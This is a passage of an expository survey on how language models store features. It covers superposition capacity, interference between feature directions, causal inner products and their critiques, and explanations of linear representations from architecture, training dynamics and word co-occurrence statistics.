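Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions superposition requires. Their version of the sum h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … has m features with strengths between −1 and 1, at most k of which are active. They asked how many dimensions d are enough to recover every strength to within a tolerance ε, whichever features are active.

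How many subspaces fit depends on how a later layer reads the features. Older results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, cover non-linear reading, such as searching for the set of strengths with the smallest total size that reproduces the activation. Linear reading allows only one dot product per feature. The table gives formulas for how the required number of dimensions grows, and their values for a million features with 10 active at once. The logarithms are natural, and the figures leave out constant factors and the dependence on ε.

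| Type of reading | Dimensions required | k = 10, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, enough | k log(m/k) | 115 |
| Linear, at least | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 |
| Linear, enough | k² log m | 1,400 |

Linear reading therefore requires many more dimensions, but the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the last row, doubling the number of features adds only about 70 dimensions, while doubling the number of active features raises the total required to about 5,500.

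The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If the cosine between every two features is below ε/k, then k active features change another feature's reading by less than ε in total. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions shrink only as 1/√d, so d must grow in proportion to k² to keep them below ε/k.

The lower bound has to allow for probes that differ from the feature vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of dot products between every probe and every feature vector. Its entries should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, but its rank can't exceed d. If d is too small, the matrix can't come close to that pattern, and some probe has a sizeable dot product with at least 2k other features. At least k of these products have the same sign, so activating those k features together makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε. Adding a constant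 and an activation function to the probe, as a neuron does, doesn't significantly raise the capacity.

With a tolerance of 0.5, the random construction in the proof needs about 22,000 dimensions for the example in the table, five times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has. But the theorem covers every combination of 10 features, including those whose errors all have the same sign. In a typical combination, the errors partly cancel. If the directions are random in 4,096 dimensions and 10 features are active at full strength, the readout for an inactive feature is typically about 0.05, and the largest error among a million features is about 0.25. A threshold at 0.5 would still separate active features from inactive ones. With 100 active features, the largest error would be about 0.8, so the threshold would fail.

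A real model's capacity therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once, and researchers can't count those without deciding what counts as a feature. An activation space can also store more features than the next layer can read separately. A layer with 10,000 neurons computes only 10,000 weighted sums of its input, so it can't read a million features separately.

### Features with several dimensions

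Engels and colleagues proposed a version of superposition for features such as weekdays. It writes the activation as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each f is now a short list of numbers, such as a day's two coordinates on a circle, and the columns of each matrix V span that feature's subspace. Few features are active at once, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, which means that no direction in one has a large cosine with any direction in another. If each f is a single number, this is ordinary superposition.

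Garg and colleagues leave the capacity of such alternatives as an open problem, but their theorem gives a rough upper estimate of the dimensions needed. If every feature has two dimensions, counting each coordinate as a separate feature doubles both m and k, so the formula k² log m gives about 5,800 dimensions instead of 1,400.

For typical inputs, the extra dimensions add much less error. A point on a unit circle has length 1, the same as a one-dimensional feature at full strength, so it causes errors of the same typical size if the circle's plane is randomly placed. In 4,096 dimensions, ten active circles would still give an unrelated feature a reading of only about 0.05. A model could therefore have many two- or three-dimensional features without losing much capacity.

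### When overlapping features cause errors

Two features can have heavily overlapping directions and still be read separately. For example, the feature directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The probe (1, −1.33) gives 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so it reads the first feature without interference from the second. Garg and colleagues show that even large collections of features can have nearly parallel directions, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

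However, this probe is sensitive to noise. If noise adds 0.3 to the second coordinate, the probe's reading changes by 0.4. If the features were perpendicular, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the probe would be (1, 0), and the same noise would not change its reading.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. They take a direction a for each concept involved and compute

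interference = largest value over i of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum covers all the other directions j and n is the number of directions. They began with small models trained to follow artificial commands such as "jump twice". The models failed more often on combinations with higher interference.

Experiments on larger models used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They measured interference by the angle between two activations, one from a question about the book's author and one from a question about George Orwell's birth year, and used it to predict whether the model would answer the combined question correctly. They included only cases where the model answered both simple questions correctly. For Llama-3.2-3B, when questions were grouped by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Averaging within groups hides much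 of the variation between questions, but interference also identified individual failures better than the overall failure rate did. Results were similar for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Lu and colleagues also tested facts in different languages. They represented each language as a subspace, using the main directions of variation in 1,200 passages, and compared it with the activation for the fact in English. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measure predicted errors in every language. In Qwen2.5-14B, it failed to predict errors in Chinese, possibly because that model has learned many facts directly in Chinese.

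An average of cosines is an awkward measure for a subspace because it depends on the choice of axes. If a fact's direction lies in a plane, its cosines with the plane's two axes are 1 and 0 when it points along one of them, but 0.71 and 0.71 when it points halfway between them. The length of its projection onto the plane would be a better measure, because it is 1 in both cases.

These results are all correlations, so two questions with similar activations may be hard to combine for some reason other than interference. A stronger test would be to move the two representations apart and check whether the model makes fewer mistakes.

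### Correcting the noise

Theory predicts that a network computing with overlapping features has to suppress interference without suppressing the features themselves. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two feature directions.

Researchers tested this in Gemma-2-9B, using pairs of directions such as wealth and gender that they had found by difference of means. They rotated activations at an early layer and measured how far they could go before the activations near the end of the network changed substantially. For a mixture, let x and y be the amounts of change along the two directions, each divided by the amount that is enough on its own. They found that the boundary approximately follows

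xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

An even mixture has to be as large as a change along one direction if p is 2 and, as the theory predicts, larger if p is greater than 2.

The average p was 2.42 for difference-of-means directions and 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 2.03–2.05 for principal components, random directions and differences between random activations. The effect is small, since at 2.42 an even mixture has to be only about 6% larger, but it was consistent across six families of models. It shows that models treat these directions differently from mixtures of them, but error correction isn't the only possible reason. The network might instead be moving activations back towards a curved surface on which they normally lie.

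### What an angle between features means

These arguments treat the angle between two features as a fact about the model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training doesn't determine such angles at the point where the model predicts a word. There, the probability of each word y is proportional to

exp(λ · γ(y))

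where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the inverse of A's transpose, all the probabilities stay the same.

The angles between directions can change even when the model's predictions do not. Suppose the direction from male to female is (1, 1) and the direction from English to French is (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we triple the first coordinate of every output vector and divide that coordinate of every activation by three, the dot products between them stay the same. But the two directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only 37° apart.

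Park and colleagues therefore looked for a way to measure angles that depends on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product that makes all separable concepts perpendicular. The version they use is

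⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all the words in the vocabulary. In the example, if C was the identity matrix before the change, it has 9 and 1 on its diagonal afterwards. The new product is (3 × 3)/9 − 1 = 0, so the two concepts are still perpendicular.

This formula depends on the assumption that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are nearly independent. Even then, many other inner products would work, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them. The main benefit of this one is that it links reading a concept to steering it. If γ̄ is a concept's direction among the output vectors, which also serves as a probe, then C⁻¹γ̄ is the vector to add to the activation to change that concept.

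They tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concept directions were close to perpendicular, with larger inner products within groups such as verb forms and languages. Capitalization also overlapped with some language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns. When they added the steering vector for gender after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

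### Random concepts look perpendicular too

Nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence that a model has organized its concepts, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Multiplying by C⁻¹ increases this tendency because it amounts to whitening the space, or rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* (Golechha and Nandi, 2024) applied the method to made-up categories of unrelated words in Gemma and found much the same right angles as for real categories.

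A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found them even when random numbers replaced the model's output vectors. It explains why with a tiny example. Suppose a model has six tokens and six dimensions, so whitening can make the six vectors exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Call three of the tokens "bleggs", and represent "blegg" by the average of their vectors. The dot product of this average with any one of the three is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. The difference between a member and the category is therefore perpendicular to the category, although "blegg" means nothing. (The essay uses the sum instead of the average, for which this relation fails.)

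The criticism applies most directly to the work on hierarchies, where Park and colleagues predicted this relation for pairs such as "mammal" and "animal". One of them replied with new controls in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*. Shuffling the words among the categories still gave right angles because each smaller category remained part of a larger one, which supports the critics. But estimating the two categories from separate sets of words eliminated the right angles for shuffled categories and preserved them for real ones. This is good evidence that real hierarchies have some structure of their own.

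Another of the new controls paired each category with a random parent, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that this proves little. If the category's vector v and the random parent's vector r are perpendicular, the dot product of v − r with r is minus the squared length of r. That can't be zero, so the right angle would disappear whatever the model had learned.

Golechha and Nandi also objected that joy and sadness looked perpendicular rather than opposite. The reply reported a cosine of 0.22 between them. It also argued that the two are separable and needn't point in opposite directions, because some contexts make both joy words and sadness words more likely.

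In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so we should expect values near zero by default. We learn more about the model from larger values, such as those within the group of languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, but this is risky without a comparison to random concepts.

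### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues argue that such disputes are partly about which changes of coordinates leave a representation essentially the same. Allowing more changes leaves fewer meaningful measurements.

| Allowed changes | Measurements that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exact number of dimensions that centred activations span; whether one subspace contains another |
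| Rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | Angles between directions; effective rank |
| Rotation and a shift | Distances; size of a steering vector; reconstruction error |

The choice is partly constrained, because some changes to a model leave its outputs exactly the same. A standard attention head, for example, compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot product. Applying any invertible matrix to the queries and compensating in the keys preserves these dot products but can change the angles between keys, so those angles are not a property of what the model computes. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject angles there.

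The claim that a feature has two dimensions is therefore more robust than the claim that it is perpendicular to another feature. The advantage is smaller in practice, because estimates of dimension based on a variance threshold can change if the coordinates are stretched unevenly. Interference, as Garg and colleagues define it, avoids this problem. It is the dot product of one feature's probe with another feature's vector, which stays the same under any invertible linear map if the probe changes to match.

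Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, with definite angles. But they argue that researchers have to show that the same angles appear in other training runs before drawing a general conclusion.

### Moving facts between models by rotation

Researchers can check whether angles are arbitrary by comparing models that different organizations trained separately. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can use another's activations after only a rotation, a shift and uniform scaling, all of which preserve angles. They used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

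For example, one model reads "The capital of Germany is". The researchers take another model's activation at the word "France", rotate and scale it, and substitute it for the first model's activation at "Germany". The transfer succeeds if the first model then answers "Paris". They fit each rotation to fewer than 5,000 facts and test it on other facts.

The rotation's median success rate across 20 pairs of models was 41%. Replacing the activation with the model's own activation for "France" succeeded 55% of the time, so the rotation achieved about three-quarters of what this kind of swap can. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. The best pair was GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different families, so a shared origin doesn't explain the result.

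This suggests that separately trained models arrange the subjects of facts at similar angles, even though the prediction task alone doesn't fix the angles at the output. It doesn't show that an exact rotation relates the models. More flexible maps rarely did better, but a general linear map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has almost 17 million parameters, and a few thousand facts may be too few to fit them well.

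When Cheng and colleagues then limited the rotation to 256 principal components in each model, it kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 256 components make up about 6% of the space, whereas predicting ordinary text takes nearly all of it. These components aren't the dimension of a single feature, because the test covered thousands of facts across 16 kinds of relation, such as capitals and authors, and many features probably share them.

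## Explanations from the architecture and the training objective

Separately trained language models arrange the subjects of facts at similar angles, probably because of something the models have in common. Besides much of their training text, they share an architecture, a training objective and a training method. Researchers have tried to explain linear representations using each of these three.

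### Features that are cheap to read

Attention heads and MLP neurons both start by taking weighted sums of the activation. A neuron, for example, computes w · h + b and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. If a feature has a direction v, a neuron can read the feature's strength in one step by using v as its weights. A layer can write the feature by adding a multiple of v, such as 3v, to the residual stream, whatever the other layers have added. The colour of an Othello stone takes more steps to read, because one layer has to multiply two features before a later layer can use the result.

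Elhage and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons to expect linear representations. Another is that neurons naturally produce them. A neuron that compares its input with a pattern activates more strongly when the match is closer, and its activation scales the neuron's output direction. The third is that they help the model generalize. If a layer learns to respond to the direction for French in news articles, it will tend to respond the same way to French in novels.

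These reasons make linear representations plausible, but they don't prove that networks must use them. Elhage and colleagues built an example of a non-linear code that a network can read over several layers, and they described their view that such codes are inefficient as an intuition. Lee and colleagues call the explanation based on ease of reading largely speculative. They also cite a counterexample from recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one token at a time. One such network encoded a token's position in concentric shells rather than along a direction, although its parts also read their inputs through weighted sums.

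If features are easier to use when a neuron can read them easily, that is a reason to expect small linear subspaces, but not necessarily one-dimensional ones. As with the curved features described earlier, a neuron can pick out a middle value, such as Wednesday, from a circle but not from a line. For features with several values, ease of reading can therefore be a reason to expect more than one dimension.

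### From probabilities to directions

The training objective allows a more exact argument. As before, each word y has a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), a formula known as the softmax of the dot products between the final activation λ and the output vectors γ(y). If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the normalizing constant cancels, and taking the logarithm gives

log (P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

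The left-hand side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" in one context changes the final activation by a vector Δ. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" change by Δ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), and every other pair of words gives a similar equation. With tens of thousands of words and a few thousand dimensions, there are normally more than enough equations to determine Δ. If the replacement changes all the log-odds by the same amounts in a second context, Δ must be the same there. If it changes them all by half as much, Δ has the same direction but half the length. So a feature that changes the log-odds in the same proportions in every context has a single direction at the last layer.

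This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the effect is the same in every context, which real text often violates. Replacing "he" with "she" makes "queen" much more likely relative to "king" in a sentence about a monarch, but barely changes their relative likelihood in a report of a chess game.

Some of the linearity also follows directly from the architecture. For any one pair of words, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, whatever the model has learned. But different pairs need not share a direction. Suppose the output vectors γ satisfy γ(queen) − γ(king) = (2, 0) and γ(woman) − γ(man) = (1, 0). Moving the activation by (1, 0) raises the first pair's log-odds by 2 and the second's by 1, so one direction works for both. If the second difference were (0, 1), each pair would need its own direction. Park and colleagues define gender as linearly represented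 in the output vectors if all such differences are parallel, and they prove that the shared direction then works as a probe for every pair. Their theorem assumes that the differences are parallel, so it does not explain why they would be.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Under those conditions, whether the property holds depends on the probabilities the model has learned, not on its random initial weights. The theorem doesn't identify which properties hold, and two real models never have exactly the same probabilities.

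The derivation also does not cover features that no pair of next words expresses. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the example of truthfulness, which has no word pair like "king" and "queen".

### Steering at the last layer

Even where the softmax formula applies exactly, a direction that works well for reading a feature can work poorly for changing it. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "He is my". Changing the gender feature should move probability from "father" to "mother" and keep the probability of "friend" the same.

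Suppose the three words have the output vectors in the table below. The difference between "mother" and "father" is (2, 0), so a probe for gender points along (1, 0). But "friend" lies further along that direction than "mother", so adding a positive multiple of (1, 0) to the activation raises the score of "friend" the most.

| Word | Output vector | Probability at first | After adding (1.95, 0) to the activation | After dual steering |
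|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | (−1, 0) | 70% | 2% | 10% |
| mother | (1, 0) | 10% | 16% | 70% |
| friend | (1.5, 1) | 20% | 82% | 20% |

Both interventions change the odds of "mother" against "father" from 1:7 to 7:1. Dual steering, which Park and colleagues propose, works with the probability-weighted average of the output vectors. It moves this average along the probe's direction, here from (−0.3, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.2), and finds the activation that produces the new average. In this example, the second coordinate of the average is the probability of "friend", which therefore stays at 0.2.

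Among all activations with the desired probe reading, dual steering provably finds one whose output distribution is closest to the original. Researchers steered verbs in Gemma-3-4B towards the third person after a phrase ending in "to build and". Along the way, ordinary steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence against a linear representation if the researchers simply added a probe's weights to the activation.

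### A model with hidden concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simple model of language to explain why different pairs of words share a direction. The model has hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word is royal and whether it is female, and each combination of values has its own token. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word can be "king" or "queen". The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the values of the fixed ones.

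Their first theorem assumes that every context that leaves a concept open gives it the same log-odds. By the softmax formula, the difference between the output vectors of any two tokens that differ only in that concept must then have the same dot product with each of these contexts' vectors. All such differences are therefore equal within the subspace that these contexts span. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent of one another, but real concepts often aren't.

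A second theorem replaces this assumption with a property of gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. When a context fixes a concept, tokens with the wrong value should have a probability of zero. The softmax can approach zero only if the dot products keep growing. Let w₁ be the vector of a context that fixes the gender as female, w₀ the vector of one that fixes it as male, and v the difference between the output vectors of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Jiang and colleagues isolate the part of the training problem that reduces

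exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v)

Suppose w₁ = (1, 0.5) and w₀ = (−1, 0.5). For v = (a, b), the expression equals e^−a × (e^(b/2) + e^(−b/2)). It falls towards zero as a grows, and for any given a it is lowest when b is zero. If v starts at (0, 3) for "king" and "queen" and at (1, −2) for "man" and "woman", the two differences start out pointing in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.89. Gradient descent then increases a without limit and shrinks b towards zero in both, so both end up pointing along (1, 0). The theorem proves this for every pair of tokens when the context vectors stay fixed. If the context vectors change as well, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, w₁ − w₀ also aligns with v, so the same direction can be used both to read the concept and to change it.

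Jiang and colleagues simulated this model with three to seven concepts with random dependencies among them. The average cosine between directions for the same concept was at least 0.97, although nothing ensured that the data satisfied the first theorem's assumption. This supports the idea that training itself promotes linearity. But the main simulations used as many dimensions as concepts, which may have left little room for any other arrangement. Each combination of fixed and open concepts also had its own freely adjustable vector. A transformer uses shared weights to compute its activations from words, so it may not reach the same solution.

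The evidence from a real model, LLaMA-2 7B, is weaker. The researchers took passages from books in two languages and averaged the differences between the final activations for each passage and its translation. They then compared the resulting direction with directions for 27 concepts in the output vectors. The French–Spanish direction from whole passages aligned better with the directions for language pairs than with those for verb forms, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were all below 0.4. The researchers suggest that one reason is that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. They also found that directions for different concepts were almost perpendicular, but this adds little evidence because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same for made-up concepts.

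### How directions align during training

Jiang and colleagues prove that alignment becomes perfect in the limit, but real networks usually don't reach that point, and alignment can fall after rising. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned*, worked out why in a case simple enough to solve exactly. They study a linear network with one hidden layer and data with two binary features, shape and colour. They compare the direction from circles to squares among red objects with that among blue objects. If the cosine between the two directions is 1, shape has a single direction.

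Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Up to a constant, the average hidden activation for each kind of object is

s·v_S + c·v_C + s·c·v_SC

The direction for shape is 2(v_S + v_SC) among red objects and 2(v_S − v_SC) among blue ones. If v_S and v_SC are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of v_SC divided by that of v_S. This is the same relation as for truth directions in affirmed and negated statements, with polarity in place of colour.

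Yang and colleagues show that, at the end of training, ν is the square root of the product of two similar ratios, one for the inputs and one for the target outputs. For example, if the ratio is 1 for the inputs and 0.04 for the targets, ν is 0.2 and the final cosine is 0.67. If either ratio is zero, the cosine is 1. Labels that give shape and colour separately have a ratio of zero, so they lead to perfect alignment. In next-token prediction, the actual next word is only one of several that could have followed, so the targets are noisier and alignment can remain incomplete.

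The path to this endpoint depends on the initial weights. If the product of the two ratios is below 1 and the cosine starts below its final value, the cosine rises above that value before coming back down. With very small initial weights, it gets close to 1 and stays there for a long time, so researchers who measure it then could mistake a temporary value for the final one. In deeper networks, the final cosine is closer to that of the targets.

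As the theory predicts, alignment in small image-recognition networks peaked higher with smaller initial weights and ended higher with more layers. The researchers tested a different prediction in language models. They had proved that in very wide networks, two common kinds of non-linear function can weaken alignment but never strengthen it. When they removed the non-linear function from the MLP just before the final activations in Gemma 4 E2B, alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English versus Spanish, and probes generalized about one percentage point better on average. This is evidence about what non-linear functions do in a finished model, but it doesn't test the account of how alignment develops while a language model is training.

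### How a truth direction could form

The targets in that theory label shape and colour directly, but ordinary text has no labels for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests that models learn to detect truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the next words better by giving false statements a higher probability.

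The evidence for such clustering comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be marked as not having happened. But an event can get this mark when the article accurately reports that it did not happen, so the marks are a poor measure of false statements.

The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of two subject–attribute pairs, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a fixed share of sequences, both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. When the number of possible attributes is large, detecting which kind of sequence it is reduces the error on the second attribute by

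−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

where p is the share of correct sequences. The benefit is a full bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, the value in the main experiment.

A simplified one-layer model shows how the truth signal can become linear. Its attention head combines what it has learned about the subject with what it has learned about the attribute. The two partly cancel if they match and leave a large remainder if they don't. This remainder points in a different direction for each false pair, so normalization is needed to separate true from false. In this step, a transformer rescales an activation to a standard length.

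For example, suppose every true pair gives (1, 0, 0), and false pairs give (1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (1, 0, 2) or (1, 0, −2). No linear classifier can separate the true pairs from the false ones, because the true point is the average of the false points. Dividing each vector by its length makes the first coordinate 1 for true pairs and about 0.45 for false ones, so a threshold on that coordinate separates them. This normalization also magnifies the model's prediction after a true pair, which makes the model more confident in the facts it has memorized.

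A one-layer transformer trained on 512 subjects finished memorizing in fewer than 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less likely to give the correct second attribute after a false first one. Transformers with two to nine layers, trained on short factual sentences, went through the same two phases.

The researchers then tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones, and adding the difference-of-means vector for truth at layer 11 made the correct answer more likely again. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that Llama uses the same mechanism, which they consider unlikely. Each transformer trained on factual sentences also learned only one kind of fact, so explaining why truth probes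 transfer between topics would require a model trained on several kinds.

Truth may also become readable much earlier in a full-sized model's training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It reports that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable in early checkpoints.

### Shared directions that fade

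Features of the context can get shared directions early in training and lose them later. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) note that a model has a reason to give similar activations to contexts that are often followed by the same words. But a long context almost never appears twice, so the training data pair it with only one next word. For balanced data of this kind, existing theory predicts that training will eventually push contexts with different next words equally far apart, whatever their meanings.

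They trained transformers on three artificial languages in which every context was unique. In the simplest, the correct output depended on which of two colours and which of four shapes were present, giving eight possible outputs. After 30 passes through the data, the similarity between two final activations closely followed the number of attributes they shared. After 10,000 passes, most of this structure had faded, and the eight outputs had moved towards equal distances from one another.

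This raises the number of dimensions from at most four, one for colour and three for shape, to the seven that eight equally distant points need. In the final arrangement, the direction from red circles to blue circles is perpendicular to the direction from red squares to blue squares, so the shapes no longer share a direction for colour. Probe accuracy alone would not reveal this change, because a linear probe can separate any two groups of equally distant points and so could still separate red from blue perfectly.

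In the other two languages, which had simple grammars, the structure also rose and then faded, although some of it survived to the end. The fading may matter little for large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the structure fades under those conditions.

### The last layer and the middle layers

The largest gap in these explanations is that the softmax results apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues point out. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), an analysis of whether next-token prediction can recover hidden concepts, also starts from the final layer's scores. But steering for sentiment works best in the middle of the network, and probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through. In one study cited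 by Lee and colleagues, probing and steering a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15 for a group of behaviours including refusal and sycophancy.

The derivation doesn't apply to a middle layer because the remaining layers come between the activation h and the output. If F is the function those layers compute, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are F(h) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). Since F is non-linear, the same change in log-odds can require different changes in h in different contexts.

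Attention might provide part of the missing argument. An attention head also applies a softmax, to the dot products of queries and keys. The logarithm of the ratio between its attention to two tokens is q · (k₁ − k₂), where q is the current token's query and k₁ and k₂ are the two tokens' keys. The same reasoning would favour a fixed direction for any feature that always shifts attention in the same way. Park and colleagues (2026) note that attention has this form but leave intermediate layers to future work.

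The argument that linear features take little computation to read applies to middle layers, since many later layers have to read from them, but it doesn't predict where linear structure should be clearest. In the deep linear networks that Yang and colleagues solved, alignment changes steadily in one direction from the first layer to the last, so it can't peak in the middle. The results from artificial languages come closer to the observed pattern. Structure based on the next word was generally strongest near the output, while structure based on the context's attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

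Part of the gap may also come from comparing different kinds of features. The theorems concern properties of the next word, such as whether it is "king" or "queen", whereas most experiments look for properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment. The final activation needs to contain only what helps predict the next word, so a property of the earlier text may well be clearer in earlier layers. Measuring the same next-word feature at every layer would show how much of the gap remains.

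## Explanations from the statistics of text

Language models represent gender with something close to a single direction and the months with a circle. The difference probably comes from the training text, since the architecture and training objective are the same for every feature. In word embeddings, researchers can derive both shapes from one statistic, how often each pair of words occurs close together. Large language models show many of the same shapes, but the evidence that they have the same cause is weaker.

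### From word counts to directions

Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and let P(i) and P(j) be their overall frequencies. For unrelated words, P(i, j) would be about P(i)P(j). Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table with one row and one column per word:

M(i, j) = 2 × (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

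The entry is 0.67 for two words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, and −0.67 for two words that occur together half as often as chance predicts. These values are close to the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), a standard measure called pointwise mutual information, which is 0.69 and −0.69 for the same pairs. But the entries of M stay between −2 and 2, while the logarithm is minus infinity for words that never occur together.

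The embedding method word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, adjusts the words' vectors as it reads through a text. Earlier work had shown that the result is approximately a factorization of the table, which means that the dot products of the vectors reproduce its entries:

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ M(i, j)

The match can't be exact with 25,000 words and only a few hundred dimensions. The best approximation keeps the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one number per word, and multiplying that number by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the word's coordinate along one direction. The table's leading eigenvectors therefore correspond to the directions along which the word vectors vary most.

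In real tables, though, about half of the eigenvalues are negative, and dot products within a single set of vectors can't reproduce those. word2vec learns two sets, one for words and one for their contexts. As with a language model's activations and output vectors, stretching one set can be offset by shrinking the other, so the shapes also depend on how training starts. Karkada and colleagues assume a starting point that keeps the two sets' shapes matched. Their theory usually predicts the components' relative sizes correctly but not their absolute sizes.

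### Why the weekdays form a circle

Suppose that the table's entry for two weekdays depends only on how far apart they are in the week. Let it be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. (These numbers are invented.)

One eigenvector is a cosine wave that completes one cycle per week, with the values 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62 from Monday to Sunday. To check this, multiply the wave by Monday's row of the table:

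1 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.62 + 0.62) + 0.3 × (−0.22 − 0.22) + 0.1 × (−0.90 − 0.90) = 1.43

Tuesday's row gives 0.89, which is 1.43 times Tuesday's value of 0.62. The other rows give the same ratio, so the eigenvalue is 1.43. A sine wave with the same period has the same eigenvalue, because shifting the week by a day leaves the table unchanged. The full set of eigenvalues follows.

| Pattern over the week | Eigenvalue | Dimensions | Share of variance around the mean |
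|---|---|---|---|
| Same value every day | 3.00 | 1 | None |
| One cycle | 1.43 | 2 | 72% |
| Two cycles | 0.32 | 2 | 16% |
| Three cycles | 0.25 | 2 | 12% |

The first pattern gives every day the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the mean. The next two place the days at equal steps around a circle with a radius of 0.64. The plane of this circle contains 72% of the variance, and the other 28% is in four more dimensions. The days therefore span six dimensions, the most that seven points can span.

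Any table whose entries depend only on distance around the week has these same eigenvectors, and the entries affect only the eigenvalues. For example, raising each day's entry with itself from 1 to 2 would add 1 to every eigenvalue. The circle would remain, but its share of the variance would fall to 49%.

### Months, years and places

Karkada and colleagues prove this for any evenly spaced words on a scale that wraps around. They call the condition translation symmetry: how often two words occur together depends on the distance between them, not on where they are on the scale. Each principal component is then a sine or cosine wave. In English Wikipedia, the months fit this condition well. Their similarity falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, except that the entries for a month with itself don't fit the curve. For an exponential curve and many points, the variance of the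 components with n cycles is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly similarity falls. The components with one cycle therefore have at most four times the variance of those with two, and at most 61% of the total. So the theory also predicts that the ring of months should bend out of its plane, as it does in real models.

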